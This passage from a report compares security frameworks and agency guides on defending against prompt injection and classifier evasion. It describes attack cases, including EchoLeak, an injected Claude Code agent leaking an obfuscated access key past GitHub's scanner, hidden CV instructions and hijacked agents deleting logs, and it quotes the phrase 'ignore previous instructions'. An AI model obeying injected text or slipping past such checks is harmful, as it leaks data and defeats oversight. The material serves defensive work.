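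The Exchange goes into most detail on monitoring. For a system that retrieves documents, OWASP recommends recording which passages entered the model's context, along with the user's identity and permissions. An investigator can then trace an indirect injection to the document that contained it and to whoever added it. OWASP advises recording identifiers and hashes (short codes computed from the text) because a log of the text itself could leak private data.

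OWASP also explains how to stop a compromised agent. The agent may keep acting while investigators work out what happened, so staff must be able to revoke its credentials or cut off its tools without the agent's cooperation. A company can rehearse this with its email assistant and time how long it takes. Even a quick response may come too late to protect the invoices, however, since sending an email takes about a second. Monitoring is more useful against attacks that unfold over hours or days.

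Some general controls for input threats, such as requiring users to log in to the model, do little about indirect injection. OWASP acknowledges that indirect injection can happen within a permitted session. For example, the sender of a malicious email doesn't need to log in, because the model processes the email during the mailbox owner's authorized session.

For evasion, the Exchange has five specific controls.

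**Evasion input handling** checks inputs for signs of tampering. One method simplifies the input slightly, for example by rounding its values, and runs the model on both versions. If the two answers differ a lot, the input may be an adversarial example that depends on very precise values.

**Evasion-robust models** are designed so that small changes to the input are less likely to alter the answer. A developer might combine several different models or avoid relying heavily on a few features. If a file classifier gives a single feature a very large weight, an attacker has an obvious target.

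**Adversarial training**, which teaches the model with altered inputs, is also among the defences in NIST's taxonomy.

**Input distortion** slightly changes every input before it reaches the model, to try to disrupt the attacker's careful alterations. Compressing an image is a common example. For a program file, the developer would distort the copy or feature list given to the classifier, since changing the program itself could break it.

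**Adversarial robust distillation** trains a second model to reproduce the first model's confidence scores, such as "80% likely to be malicious", rather than plain labels. This is meant to smooth out the sharp changes in score that attackers exploit. OWASP advises care because security researchers have questioned how well the method works.

A team that owns its classifier could start from these entries. A company that bought one can't retrain it, so it would mostly be limited to checking or distorting inputs, and only if the product allows that. OWASP also lists anomalous input handling, a general control that flags inputs very different from the training data and requires no knowledge of what attacks look like. It may catch clumsy attacks, but it is less promising against attackers who add ordinary features to malware, because this makes their files resemble harmless ones.

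Rate limits help less against evasion attacks that need few queries. OWASP estimates that adversarial patches, small changes confined to one part of an input, need only tens of queries. Under a limit of one query a minute, an attacker can send 30 queries in half an hour, which leaves the defender little time to react.

An attacker can also weaken the limit by using several accounts. Ten accounts can get through a week's worth of queries in about 17 hours. OWASP therefore suggests an overall cap as well as per-user limits, and identity checks or similar steps that make new accounts harder to create.

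Estimates of this kind indicate how long an attack would take, but finding out whether a hardened classifier would resist it requires actually attacking the classifier. The Exchange is clearer about responsibility than the Top 10 lists. Where a control is impractical for the model's provider but feasible for the company deploying the model, OWASP requires the provider to delegate the task explicitly and document the delegation.

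### How ATLAS links attacks to mitigations

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes attacks from the attacker's point of view. A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way to achieve it, and a mitigation is a measure against one or more techniques. Case studies show how attackers or researchers combined techniques. Release 2026.07, from the end of July, contains 16 tactics and 37 mitigations.

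ATLAS changes quickly, so a company that bases its defences on it should note which release it used and check later ones for changes. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. They also describe a project, supported by 16 companies, that contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

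Each technique also has a maturity rating. A technique is "feasible" if research suggests it would work, "demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if real attackers have used it. MITRE rates direct prompt injection as realized but indirect prompt injection only as demonstrated, which fits with the small number of prompt injections in OWASP's incident data. It rates evasion as realized. One case study describes two people in China who fooled a tax office's face recognition system by hijacking the camera feed and collected $77 million through fake invoices.

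#### The entry for prompt injection

MITRE lists direct, indirect and "triggered" variants of prompt injection (AML.T0051). In triggered injection, the malicious text has no effect until a user's action or a system event activates it. An email that does nothing until the recipient asks a related question would count as triggered.

Seven mitigations attach to the entry:

- control who can use the model
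- put guardrails around it, such as filters and checks on its actions
- give it written guidelines
- train it to behave safely
- log its inputs and outputs
- validate what passes between the agent, its tools and its data
- run red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system

None of these seven is mainly intended to limit the agent's permissions. MITRE lists mitigations for that under a separate technique, AML.T0053, in which an attacker uses an agent's tools. They include least privilege, human approval, isolation of tools, and a rule to restrict tools once untrusted data enters the model's context. MITRE justifies that rule by noting that untrusted data can contain prompt injections, but doesn't link it to the prompt injection entry. Someone who reads only that entry will miss some of the most useful controls.

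This arrangement is logical, since fooling the model and misusing its tools are different steps, and each can happen without the other. But it makes ATLAS harder to use as a checklist, because the defender has to work out the whole attack before looking up the controls.

The short rule on untrusted data also leaves a lot open. The email assistant reads untrusted data almost every time someone uses it, so the rule would in practice require the user to confirm nearly every action. MITRE recognises that approvals take time and suggests matching them to the consequences of the action. A sensible version might let the assistant label messages freely but require confirmation before it sends anything.

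In ATLAS, MITRE breaks the EchoLeak attack into 12 steps, from the researchers' preparation of the text to the harm to the victim. Prompt injection is only one of them. In the next step, Copilot gathers private material, and MITRE lists logging, permission limits and isolation as controls for that technique. A defender can use the breakdown to look for the step that is easiest to block.

The July release lists no mitigation for one technique in the chain, leaking data through a displayed image. OWASP's advice on output handling covers it, so a defender would do better with both catalogues than with ATLAS alone.

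Another case study shows that a system can have a listed control and still be vulnerable. Researchers planted instructions for an automated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in content on GitHub. The agent's command-line tool ran in isolation and without access to secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside that isolation. MITRE records that the agent used the file reader to obtain an access key, then revealed it in a slightly altered form that GitHub's scanner for leaked keys did not recognise. The developer could have truthfully reported that it used isolation, and an auditor would have had to test each tool separately to find the problem.

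#### The entry for evasion

"Evade AI Model", AML.T0015, covers altered data and deepfakes that fool a model designed for authentic material. MITRE links it to three tactics: getting into a system, avoiding detection and causing harm. Malware that a file classifier labels as safe is a clear example of avoiding detection.

This entry also has seven mitigations. Two of them, deepfake detection and the use of several independent sensors, are irrelevant to a file classifier. The other five are:

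- harden the model, for example by adversarial training
- combine several different models
- process inputs to remove or disrupt the attacker's changes
- detect adversarial inputs and block them
- run red-team exercises

The notes that connect these mitigations to the attack are very brief. For model hardening, MITRE writes only that "Hardened models are more difficult to evade." The full mitigation entries do name specific methods, but they don't explain how to choose among them or carry them out.

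Warnings about the controls' limits are also uneven. MITRE rightly advises testing input processing against attackers who know about it. It gives no such advice for detection, even though Vassilev and colleagues found that many detectors failed against attackers who knew about them. MITRE also lists defensive distillation as a way to harden a model but omits OWASP's caution about it.

As with prompt injection, MITRE lists some relevant controls under a different technique. It places rate limits and restrictions on how much detail the model reveals under crafting adversarial data, because they interfere with the attacker's preparation. The separate listing is helpful here because MITRE links rate limits to attacks that refine an input through repeated queries, but not to attacks developed on a substitute model, where rate limits would have no effect.

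In the case study of Cylance's malware detector, researchers found a single string of text that got malware past the detector when added to the end of a file. A developer might respond by discarding unused text before the classifier scores a file, but an attacker who learned of this could put the text somewhere else. MITRE's advice on testing is meant to cover this kind of adaptation.

#### Testing and responsibility in ATLAS

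ATLAS became more useful for testing in July 2026, when MITRE added a detailed mitigation on red-team exercises. The team first maps the system, agrees on limits and defines what would count as success. It then carries out the attacks and records how the controls respond. Finally, it assigns each weakness to someone, checks the repair and turns confirmed failures into repeatable tests. To test for indirect injection, the team places harmless but recognisable instructions in documents or messages that the system reads. MITRE lets each team decide what failure rate is acceptable.

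Cunningham and Dotter describe code that imitates prompt injection attacks on company chatbots and works with different models. In May 2026 they said MITRE planned to publish it and add it to Caldera, its tool for simulating attackers. Adam Wilson (2025), in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, applies automated testing to one mitigation, the written guidelines that a developer gives to a model. He concludes that tests during the build stage can measure how well such guidelines resist prompt injection. A developer could run these tests after every change to the system prompt.

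MITRE lists the stages of development at which each mitigation applies, but doesn't assign mitigations to the maker or the user of a model. Model hardening applies during data preparation and model engineering, so in practice it falls to whoever trains the classifier. Permission limits apply at deployment, so they fall to whoever sets up the assistant. A company that buys both systems can use these stages to separate the measures it can take itself from those it has to ask its supplier about.

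### Google's framework and the CoSAI risk map

Google's framework centres on the division of responsibility. Its risk map distinguishes model creators, who train models, from model consumers, who use them to build products. In September 2025 Google gave the map to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that develops it as the CoSAI Risk Map.

Google's original map attaches three controls to prompt injection:

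- validate and clean inputs, so that hostile queries don't reach the model
- validate and clean outputs before they reach a user or another program
- train and test the model with adversarial inputs

Google lists only one of the three controls, adversarial training and testing, for model evasion. It assigns all three to both creators and consumers. This makes sense for the email assistant, because the model's creator can train the model to resist injection and the company that builds the assistant can filter its mail and check its actions. For the file classifier, the shared assignment obscures the fact that the company that bought it can test it with attacks but only the vendor can retrain it.

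Google, like MITRE, separates injection from its consequences. It lists limits on an agent's permissions and the requirement for user approval under "rogue actions", the risk that an agent does something harmful, whether or not an attacker caused it. A reader who follows only the prompt injection entry would again end up with only filters and training, and might leave the assistant free to send mail.

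The map describes each control in a sentence or two. These descriptions would help a manager decide which team or supplier to call, but an engineer would need another source to build the controls. The descriptions also include no test procedure and little about how a control can fail.

### The most specific catalogue for each attack

| Catalogue | Most useful detail on prompt injection | Most useful detail on evasion | Main weakness |
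|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 lists | Permissions and approvals for assistants and agents | None | Little on how to test |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Layers of defence, logging and containment | Five specific controls | Length, and no pass mark for tests |
| MITRE ATLAS | Step-by-step attacks and red-team tests | Seven mitigations and real cases | Short on how to build controls |
| Google SAIF | Who can apply each control | One control | Very short descriptions |

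For the email assistant, OWASP's entry on excessive agency is the best starting point. Its advice is specific enough for a developer to follow in an afternoon, and it doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. The AI Exchange is the better source for a company that wants to monitor the assistant and shut it down if something goes wrong. ATLAS is most useful after that, as a source of attacks to test on the assistant.

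The AI Exchange is also the most specific catalogue for the file classifier, because it discusses each evasion control and its limits separately. ATLAS is a useful second source for a red team. A company that buys its classifier can do relatively little with either directly, but it can use the entries to ask the vendor which of these controls the product uses, which attacks the vendor tested them against, and whether the testers knew how the controls worked.

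## Technical guides from national cybersecurity agencies

Catalogues describe controls one at a time, but national cybersecurity agencies also advise on how to design and run a whole system. Three recent guides are from Germany's BSI (November 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (December 2025) and a group of agencies from five countries (May 2026). All three concern language models, so the owner of a file classifier needs older publications.

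### The BSI's guide to attacks on language models

The BSI wrote *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice* for developers and IT managers who operate a ready-made model such as OpenAI's GPT, according to *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025). The BSI uses "evasion" broadly to include prompt injection and jailbreaking.

The BSI describes an attack by its goal, its mechanism, any disguise, its entry point, the component it targets and the attacker's position, according to a summary in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026). In the invoice attack on the email assistant, the goal is to steal documents and the mechanism is a plainly worded request, perhaps hidden in white text. The attack enters through the mailbox and targets the model, which controls the tool that sends mail. The attacker is an outsider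 with no account. Describing the attack this way helps rule out controls that won't work, such as banning abusive users.

In *BSI*, a summary written for the German IT company ayedo, Hussain explains that the BSI's guide divides attack mechanisms into coherent and incoherent text. Coherent attacks use normal language, such as a role-playing game or gradual persuasion over several messages. Incoherent attacks use encoded text or strings of characters that mean nothing to a person. A filter that looks for improbable text may catch incoherent attacks but will probably miss an attack written as a polite email about invoices.

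Attackers can also hide instructions in metadata, logs or compressed archives. A filter therefore has to examine everything the model will receive, including unpacked attachments, not just the text a person would see.

The BSI arranges its countermeasures on four levels. The examples in the last column apply them to the email assistant.

| Level | Main countermeasures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | Filters before and after the model, structured prompts, training against attacks | Screen each email and mark where it starts and ends |
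| Data and execution | Sandboxing (running software in isolation), least privilege | Open attachments in isolation and use a read-only login |
| External interaction | Secure design patterns, as few actions as possible | Remove the command that forwards mail |
| Organisation | Labels on the model's output, traceable reasons for decisions, incident response | Record which emails each summary used |

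Least privilege limits what the application's login can reach, while the BSI's "model action privilege minimization" limits which actions the model can trigger. For example, an email application may need a login that can send mail because its owner writes replies in it, but the model inside the application may not need a send command.

Many of the guide's intended readers can't apply the training measures themselves, because they rent a model from a provider.

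Hussain describes two of the design patterns. One, the "dual LLM" pattern, resembles NIST's suggestion to give several models different permissions. In the email assistant, one model would summarise the mail and have no tools, while a second would handle the owner's commands and never read the mail. Ordinary code has to show the summary directly to the owner, because passing it to the second model as text could also pass on an injected instruction.

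In "plan-then-execute", the system breaks a task into steps that it can check before carrying them out. If the owner asks the assistant to send the latest invoice total to a colleague, the system plans three steps (find the invoice, extract the total, send it to the colleague's address) before it opens any email. An instruction in the invoice then can't add a fourth step.

The BSI suggests that companies start with a risk analysis and a baseline set of measures. Hussain's examples from that set are minimising the actions a model can take, labelling data and recording reasons, and using structured prompts. Only the first restricts a model that an attacker has already hijacked, so limiting the list of actions is the best use of a developer's time if they have only one day.

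The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes the BSI's statement that there is "no single bullet proof solution". The BSI also warns that its list of measures is not exhaustive and that the value of each measure depends on the case, and it tells readers to keep up with new research themselves.

The guide is concrete enough for an engineer to build from. The BSI checked that existing tools or software libraries offer the countermeasures, and it included a checklist and use cases that show how to fit them into a system. That is more practical help than ATLAS gives. However, the BSI drew its findings from public sources, and a measure's presence in a library is no evidence that it stops attacks. Engineers still have to test each measure in their own system.

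The BSI's guide to generative AI (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024) puts the countermeasures for language models in one chapter, with a table that matches them to risks, because one measure often counters several risks. The BSI also worked with its French counterpart, ANSSI, on a paper that Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) dates to August 2025. The paper applies "zero trust", the principle that nothing gets access merely because it is already inside the system. ANSSI's page *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) recommends limiting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and having people supervise critical ones.

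### The NCSC's argument against a complete fix

David C objects to the SQL comparison because of how engineers fixed older attacks. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker supplies data that the computer runs as instructions. Some processors now prevent this by tagging each area of memory with its purpose, so the machine enforces the boundary between data and instructions, as it does when parameterised queries keep data and commands apart in a database.

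A language model has no such boundary, and David C regards detection, training and data marking as attempts to impose one. He thinks there is a good chance that a complete fix will never arrive. He therefore advises companies to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, which remains after they have applied their controls. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

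David C's design advice starts from the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the model's tools. If an assistant can search a mailbox and send messages, the attacker could read everything in the mailbox and write to anyone in the owner's name. He wants developers to limit those actions with ordinary code, which applies the same rule every time, instead of concentrating on keeping malicious text away from the model.

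He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can send mail to the owner but can't read the mailbox, so an assistant handling a stranger's email should only be able to show text to the owner. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot would not have been allowed to retrieve confidential documents while processing an outsider's message.

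The rule is simple to state but hard to apply. If the owner asks the assistant to compare a supplier's offer with the company's confidential budget, the assistant needs the outsider's text and the private file together, which the rule forbids. A developer could make an exception and block every route out of the system while both are in use, including the loading of images from the web. The developer would also have to decide how long the restriction lasts, since the supplier's text may stay in the assistant's memory after the task ends. An email's apparent sender is also poor evidence of who wrote it, because attackers can forge addresses and a colleague may forward a stranger's words.

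David C sees some value in making attacks harder. Marking outside content, even with simple tags, can make a model less likely to follow instructions in it. He warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them endlessly, and against any product sold with a promise to "stop" prompt injection.

He advises companies to log and investigate failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, and some of them will cause the model to make tool calls that fail, so a company that investigates these failures may notice the attack before it succeeds. Monitoring is less useful if the attacker can practise on their own copy of the same assistant.

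An engineer could implement the privilege rule in code and test whether a stranger's email can trigger a forbidden action. But David C gives no test procedure, and his post is too short to resolve the harder cases. The post is most useful at the design stage, when a team can still decide not to give the model a tool.

### Where separation outside the model works

The argument about tokens applies to the model, but a developer can separate instructions from data in the software around it. David C accepts this and points readers to designs from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. The amount of risk such a design removes depends on the attacker's goal.

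Plan-then-execute is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query. The assistant fixes its steps before it reads the mail, just as a database fixes the structure of a query before it inserts the user's text. In the invoice total example, an injected instruction can't change the recipient because that address came from the owner's request. If the code enforces the plan correctly, this particular attack is impossible rather than just harder or less likely.

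The attacker can still influence the total, however. The model has to read the invoice to find the number, and text in the invoice could persuade it to report a different one. Two other requests are harder to protect:

- "Reply to whoever sent the last invoice." The recipient now depends on the mailbox, so an attacker can become the recipient by sending an invoice.
- "Do what Anna's email asks." The steps themselves come from the email, so the system can't fix them before it reads the message.

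David C's own example describes an attack that is even harder to prevent. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him. The model needs no tools to score CVs, so limiting its actions wouldn't stop the candidate from getting a higher score. A second opinion from a person would help, but the model's judgement could still be manipulated.

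His conclusion therefore holds for attacks on what a model reports or decides, but it is too pessimistic about actions that the surrounding code can forbid. A company could block the email assistant from forwarding messages to strangers, though it would still have to accept an occasional misleading summary.

The history of SQL injection also suggests that awareness alone is not enough. The attack dates from the 1990s and, by David C's account, peaked around 2010, even though a proper fix was possible. It became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Warning developers about prompt injection, the first step in his advice, will probably achieve less than tools that deny a model dangerous permissions by default.

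### Joint guidance on AI agents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May. CISA wrote this guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models. In their example, a phishing email causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Malicious instructions can also arrive through web searches. The agencies group risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, but don't rank prompt injection against other threats. They pay most attention to what a hijacked agent can access.

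In one scenario, an organperation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity.

In another scenario, an agent installs security updates on company devices. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes evidence because its own permissions allow it to. To prevent this, the system has to check the permissions of both the requester and the agent.

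The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, which vary in precision. Those on identity are specific enough to implement. Each agent gets its own cryptographic keys, the operator keeps a register of approved agents, and the system refuses any agent or key that isn't on it. But like login requirements, these controls do little against indirect injection, because a hijacked agent still has valid keys and is still registered.

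The recommendations on injection itself are much vaguer. The agencies advise developers to give instructions a clear order of priority, validate inputs, and add "prompt injection filters and semantic analysis". They say input controls only partly mitigate the risks, but they don't explain how to choose a filter or how many attacks it should catch.

The advice on approval is better. The agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Otherwise an injected instruction could lead the agent to skip approval. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. This adds less protection than it appears to if the agents run on the same model and read the same email, because an injection that works on one may well work on the others.

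The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last updated in September, keeps this restriction. Taken literally, the restriction rules out the email assistant, since most business mailboxes contain something confidential. Yet other recommendations cover credentials for "high-impact or privileged actions", which an agent confined to low-risk work would hardly need. A company that has already given its agents more responsibility can still use those recommendations, but it has gone beyond what the agencies consider safe.

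One of the guidance's strengths is that it makes clear whether developers, vendors or operators are responsible for each group of practices. The agencies also advise operators to consult the developers' practices when they buy an agent.

Small changes in wording can alter the results of current evaluations, and the agencies write that such gaps make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They recommend red-team exercises and isolated test environments. They also recommend running the same prompt repeatedly, because an agent may respond differently each time.

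A developer who tries each attack once and sees none succeed has learned very little. If an injection works in 5% of runs and the runs are independent, a single test will miss it 95% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one success in n runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 64% for 20 runs and 95% for 60.

### Building and testing an assistant from the guides

The guides are more useful together than separately. A developer who wanted to build the email assistant from them could proceed as follows:

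1. Write down what an attacker could do with direct access to each tool, as David C suggests, and remove every tool the assistant doesn't need.
2. Split the assistant in two. The joint guidance proposes separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, which fit the BSI's dual LLM pattern: the reader sees the mail, and the actuator can send messages but never sees the mail.
3. Have ordinary code check permission each time the actuator tries to send something, and ask the owner to approve any outside recipient.
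4. Log every refused action and alert someone when refusals pile up.

The developer can test each step. To check the split, she can plant a harmless instruction in an email, request a summary 60 times and count how often the system tries to send anything. To check approval, she can plant an email that says the owner has already agreed. She can also withdraw a permission halfway through a session and see whether the next message still goes out. The joint guidance warns about this fault, in which a system keeps relying on an old decision to allow something. To check the alerts, she can cause a few refusals and see whether anyone is notified.

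The developer has to work out most of these tests herself. Neither David C nor the joint guidance sets an acceptable failure rate, so the company also has to decide how many successful injections in 60 runs would delay a launch. No injection should succeed in the tests of permission and approval, because ordinary code enforces both.

### Older guidance for classifiers

BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a study of neural networks, is the most relevant of the agencies' publications for classical evasion. It presents defences against evasion and several other attacks, along with guidelines for verifying and certifying networks. It covers much more of what a classifier's developer needs than BSI's 2025 guide does, despite the later guide's title.

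The study's focus on neural networks limits where it applies. Many malware detectors use decision trees instead, and methods for verifying neural networks don't carry over to them directly. A team should check what kind of model its detector uses before relying on the study.

The 2026 joint guidance mentions adversarial examples in only one sentence, which warns that they can cause misclassifications "in critical security contexts". The guidance covers agents built on language models, so none of its recommendations addresses a standalone classifier. But such agents may depend on a classifier. If the email assistant opens any attachment that the file classifier has passed, one file that evades the classifier can expose the assistant to hostile content. The agencies' general advice on isolation applies here, and the assistant should open attachments in a sandbox whatever the classifier's verdict.

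David C's advice on failed attempts also applies to malware detectors. Someone refining a malicious file against a live detector will probably submit a series of similar files, and the detector will flag the early ones. An operator who groups flagged files by similarity and source could notice the series before a version gets through, unless the attacker refined the file on a substitute model.

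## NIST and ISO frameworks for managing AI risk

The technical guides leave some decisions to the company, such as how many successful injections in 60 test runs should delay a launch. A management framework sets out a process for making and reviewing them, but the company still chooses its own defences.

Two companies can therefore follow the same framework and end up with different email assistants. One may decide that nobody needs the assistant to send mail, and remove that command. The other may keep the command, add a filter for injected instructions and accept the remaining risk. A malicious email that gets through can do far more harm at the second company, where the assistant can still send mail.

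### Prompt injection in the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, calls it "outcome-based rather than prescriptive", which means it describes the results an organisation should achieve but not how to achieve them. Organisations repeat the framework's four functions throughout an AI system's life. The examples below apply these functions to the two test cases.

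| Function | Purpose | Email assistant | File classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and assign accountability | Name the manager who can approve an assistant that sends mail | Name the person responsible for missed malware |
| Map | Identify the risks | List who can get text into the model and what its tools can do | List the ways an attacker could alter a file without breaking it |
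| Measure | Assess how likely and severe the risks are | Plant harmless instructions in emails and count how often the assistant obeys | Count how many altered malware files the classifier misses |
| Manage | Reduce the risks or accept them | Remove the send command, or record who accepted the risk of keeping it | Ask the vendor to retrain the model, or add a second detector |

The process depends heavily on what the people doing the mapping already know. A team that has never heard of indirect injection could work through all four functions conscientiously and still miss it. The OWASP and MITRE catalogues help at this stage by listing what to look for.

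The AI RMF also covers more than security. Its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI include fairness, privacy and explainability as well as "secure and resilient". For cybersecurity, NIST refers readers to its other frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Framework, which applies to all kinds of computer systems.

In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which adapts the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. Dhiman counts 12 risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions, each linked to one of the four functions. One area is information security, and the suggested actions include red-teaming against prompt injection and adversarial examples. The profile makes the Map stage depend less on a team's own knowledge, but the team still has to choose the attacks and decide what result is good enough.

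### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. It has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for managing information security, so an organisation certified to that standard already has many of the management processes it needs. Both standards use the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which the organisation plans its measures, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

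Dhiman describes the standard's four annexes. Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, and Annex B explains how to implement them. Annex C lists AI-specific sources of risk, such as model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because its input data has changed. Annex D covers how to use the standard in different sectors.

A company following a general risk process can mistake an attack for drift. If a file classifier starts to miss more malware, the cause may be drift, meaning that ordinary malware has changed since the vendor trained the model, or attackers may be deliberately altering their files. Retraining on recent samples may fix drift, but a determined attacker will adapt to the retrained model. A company that attributes every drop in accuracy to drift could follow its own procedures for years without investigating evasion.

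The standard requires a risk assessment, and also an impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. The organisation decides which risks are unacceptable, based on its circumstances, its contracts and the law. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 27090, covers specific attacks on AI.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. It covers the organisation's processes, not the security of particular products. A customer who buys an email assistant from a certified supplier can expect the supplier to have assessed its risks and kept records, but should ask for the results of any attempts to hijack the assistant, since certification doesn't guarantee that anyone has tried. The customer should also check which company holds the certificate, because the company that trained the model may be certified while the one that built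 the assistant is not.

Following either framework can have legal value. According to Dhiman, a company accused of violating Colorado's original AI Act could base an affirmative defence on following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The state repealed and replaced that act in 2026.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST gives more detail on security in a draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. The Cybersecurity Framework divides security into six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) and 106 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome such as "Incidents are contained". Megas and colleagues go through all 106 and note what AI changes. They do this for three focus areas:

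- Secure, which is about protecting the AI systems an organisation uses
- Defend, which is about using AI to improve cyber defence
- Thwart, which is about resisting attackers who use AI

The email assistant belongs under Secure, which includes using AI to summarise emails as an example. The file classifier belongs under both Secure and Defend, because it is an AI system that needs protection and is also a security tool.

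Each subcategory has a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 ("foundational") in each focus area. Megas and colleagues say that foundational is not the same as low. They call the ratings subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. Where AI changes nothing, they write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", a phrase that takes up a large share of the tables.

These are the subcategories that mention prompt injection or model evasion by name:

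| Subcategory | Attack | Advice | Focus area and priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RM-04, options for responding to risk | Prompt injection | Set out responses tailored to the attack | Defend, 3 |
| ID.RA-02, threat intelligence | Prompt injection | Watch academic journals for new techniques | Secure, 2 |
| ID.RA-02, threat intelligence | Prompt injection | Collect reports from research and shared sources such as ATLAS | Defend, 2 |
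| PR.AT-02, training for specialists | Prompt injection | Cover the attack in training and red-teaming | Defend, 1 |
| RC.RP-06, the end of recovery | Prompt injection | Record how the organisation stopped the attack | Defend, 3 |
| ID.RA-01, finding vulnerabilities | Model evasion | Include the attack in vulnerability management | Defend, 1 |

Only one of the five mentions of prompt injection is under Secure, where the owner of an email assistant would look first, and it recommends reading journals. In one subcategory, Defend calls for tailored responses to prompt injection, while the advice under Secure is that standard practices apply. This difference is hard to justify, because an assistant that reads emails from strangers all day is at least as exposed to injection as a tool used by a security team.

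Under Secure, Megas and colleagues more often use the term "adversarial input". They rate it priority 1 in several subcategories, including those on finding vulnerabilities, training staff, monitoring systems and investigating the cause of an incident. They don't define the term and have left the glossary for a later draft. A malicious email is plausibly an adversarial input, but a reader who associates "adversarial" with altered images might not recognize it as one.

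#### Advice that helps against injection without naming it

Some of the most useful advice for the email assistant is in subcategories that don't mention prompt injection. Megas and colleagues give least privilege priority 1 under Secure. They recommend setting separate permission policies for AI systems and giving each agent only the permissions its role requires. They also warn that attackers may manipulate a system built on a language model into running code. Organisations should usually restrict or isolate the system's ability to run code, require approval for it, or remove it.

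Megas and colleagues compare two ways to retrieve information. With an ordinary database query, a developer can control exactly which records come back. An AI system that searches by meaning returns whatever seems relevant, so it is harder to control what it shares. The EchoLeak attack exploited this kind of search by getting Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email together with confidential files. Megas and colleagues rate protecting data in use as priority 1, and suggest output filtering, pattern detection and access control under Defend.

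If an attack succeeds, the guidance advises the organisation to reduce the model's access to data, tools and networks, then use logs to find the problem. For an email assistant, this could mean withdrawing its permission to send mail while someone works out which message caused the attack. The guidance rates incident response plans as only priority 3 under Secure, so a company that works through the list in numerical order could launch its assistant before planning how to respond to an attack.

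#### Advice for the file classifier

The file classifier fares better. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues give priority 1 to keeping defences running during an attack. They suggest adversarial training, combining several models, and automatically switching to a trusted earlier version of the model. Switching back helps if someone has tampered with the current version, but it is less likely to help against evasion, because the earlier version may well have the same weakness. They acknowledge this problem under Secure, noting that building a new model to resist a newly discovered attack may be difficult.

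They also warn about how companies measure performance, since accuracy alone can mislead. If 100 of 10,000 files are malicious, a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate. Two other measures are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

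Megas and colleagues caution that F1 can also hide important differences between classifiers. If classifier A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and classifier B has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, both have an F1 score of 0.72. On the same 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, A misses 40 malicious files and raises about 7 false alarms, while B misses 10 and raises 60. A company worried about evasion would probably prefer B, and should measure recall again on altered files.

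The draft also includes a warning for companies whose detectors keep learning from daily activity. An attacker can repeatedly set off alarms while doing no damage, until the model learns to treat that behaviour as harmless. The attacker can then do real damage the same way without raising an alarm. This attack changes the model, so it isn't evasion, but a company that constantly retrains its detector to counter evasion could end up worse off because of it. Megas and colleagues advise turning off such learning or checking the data first.

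#### References and status

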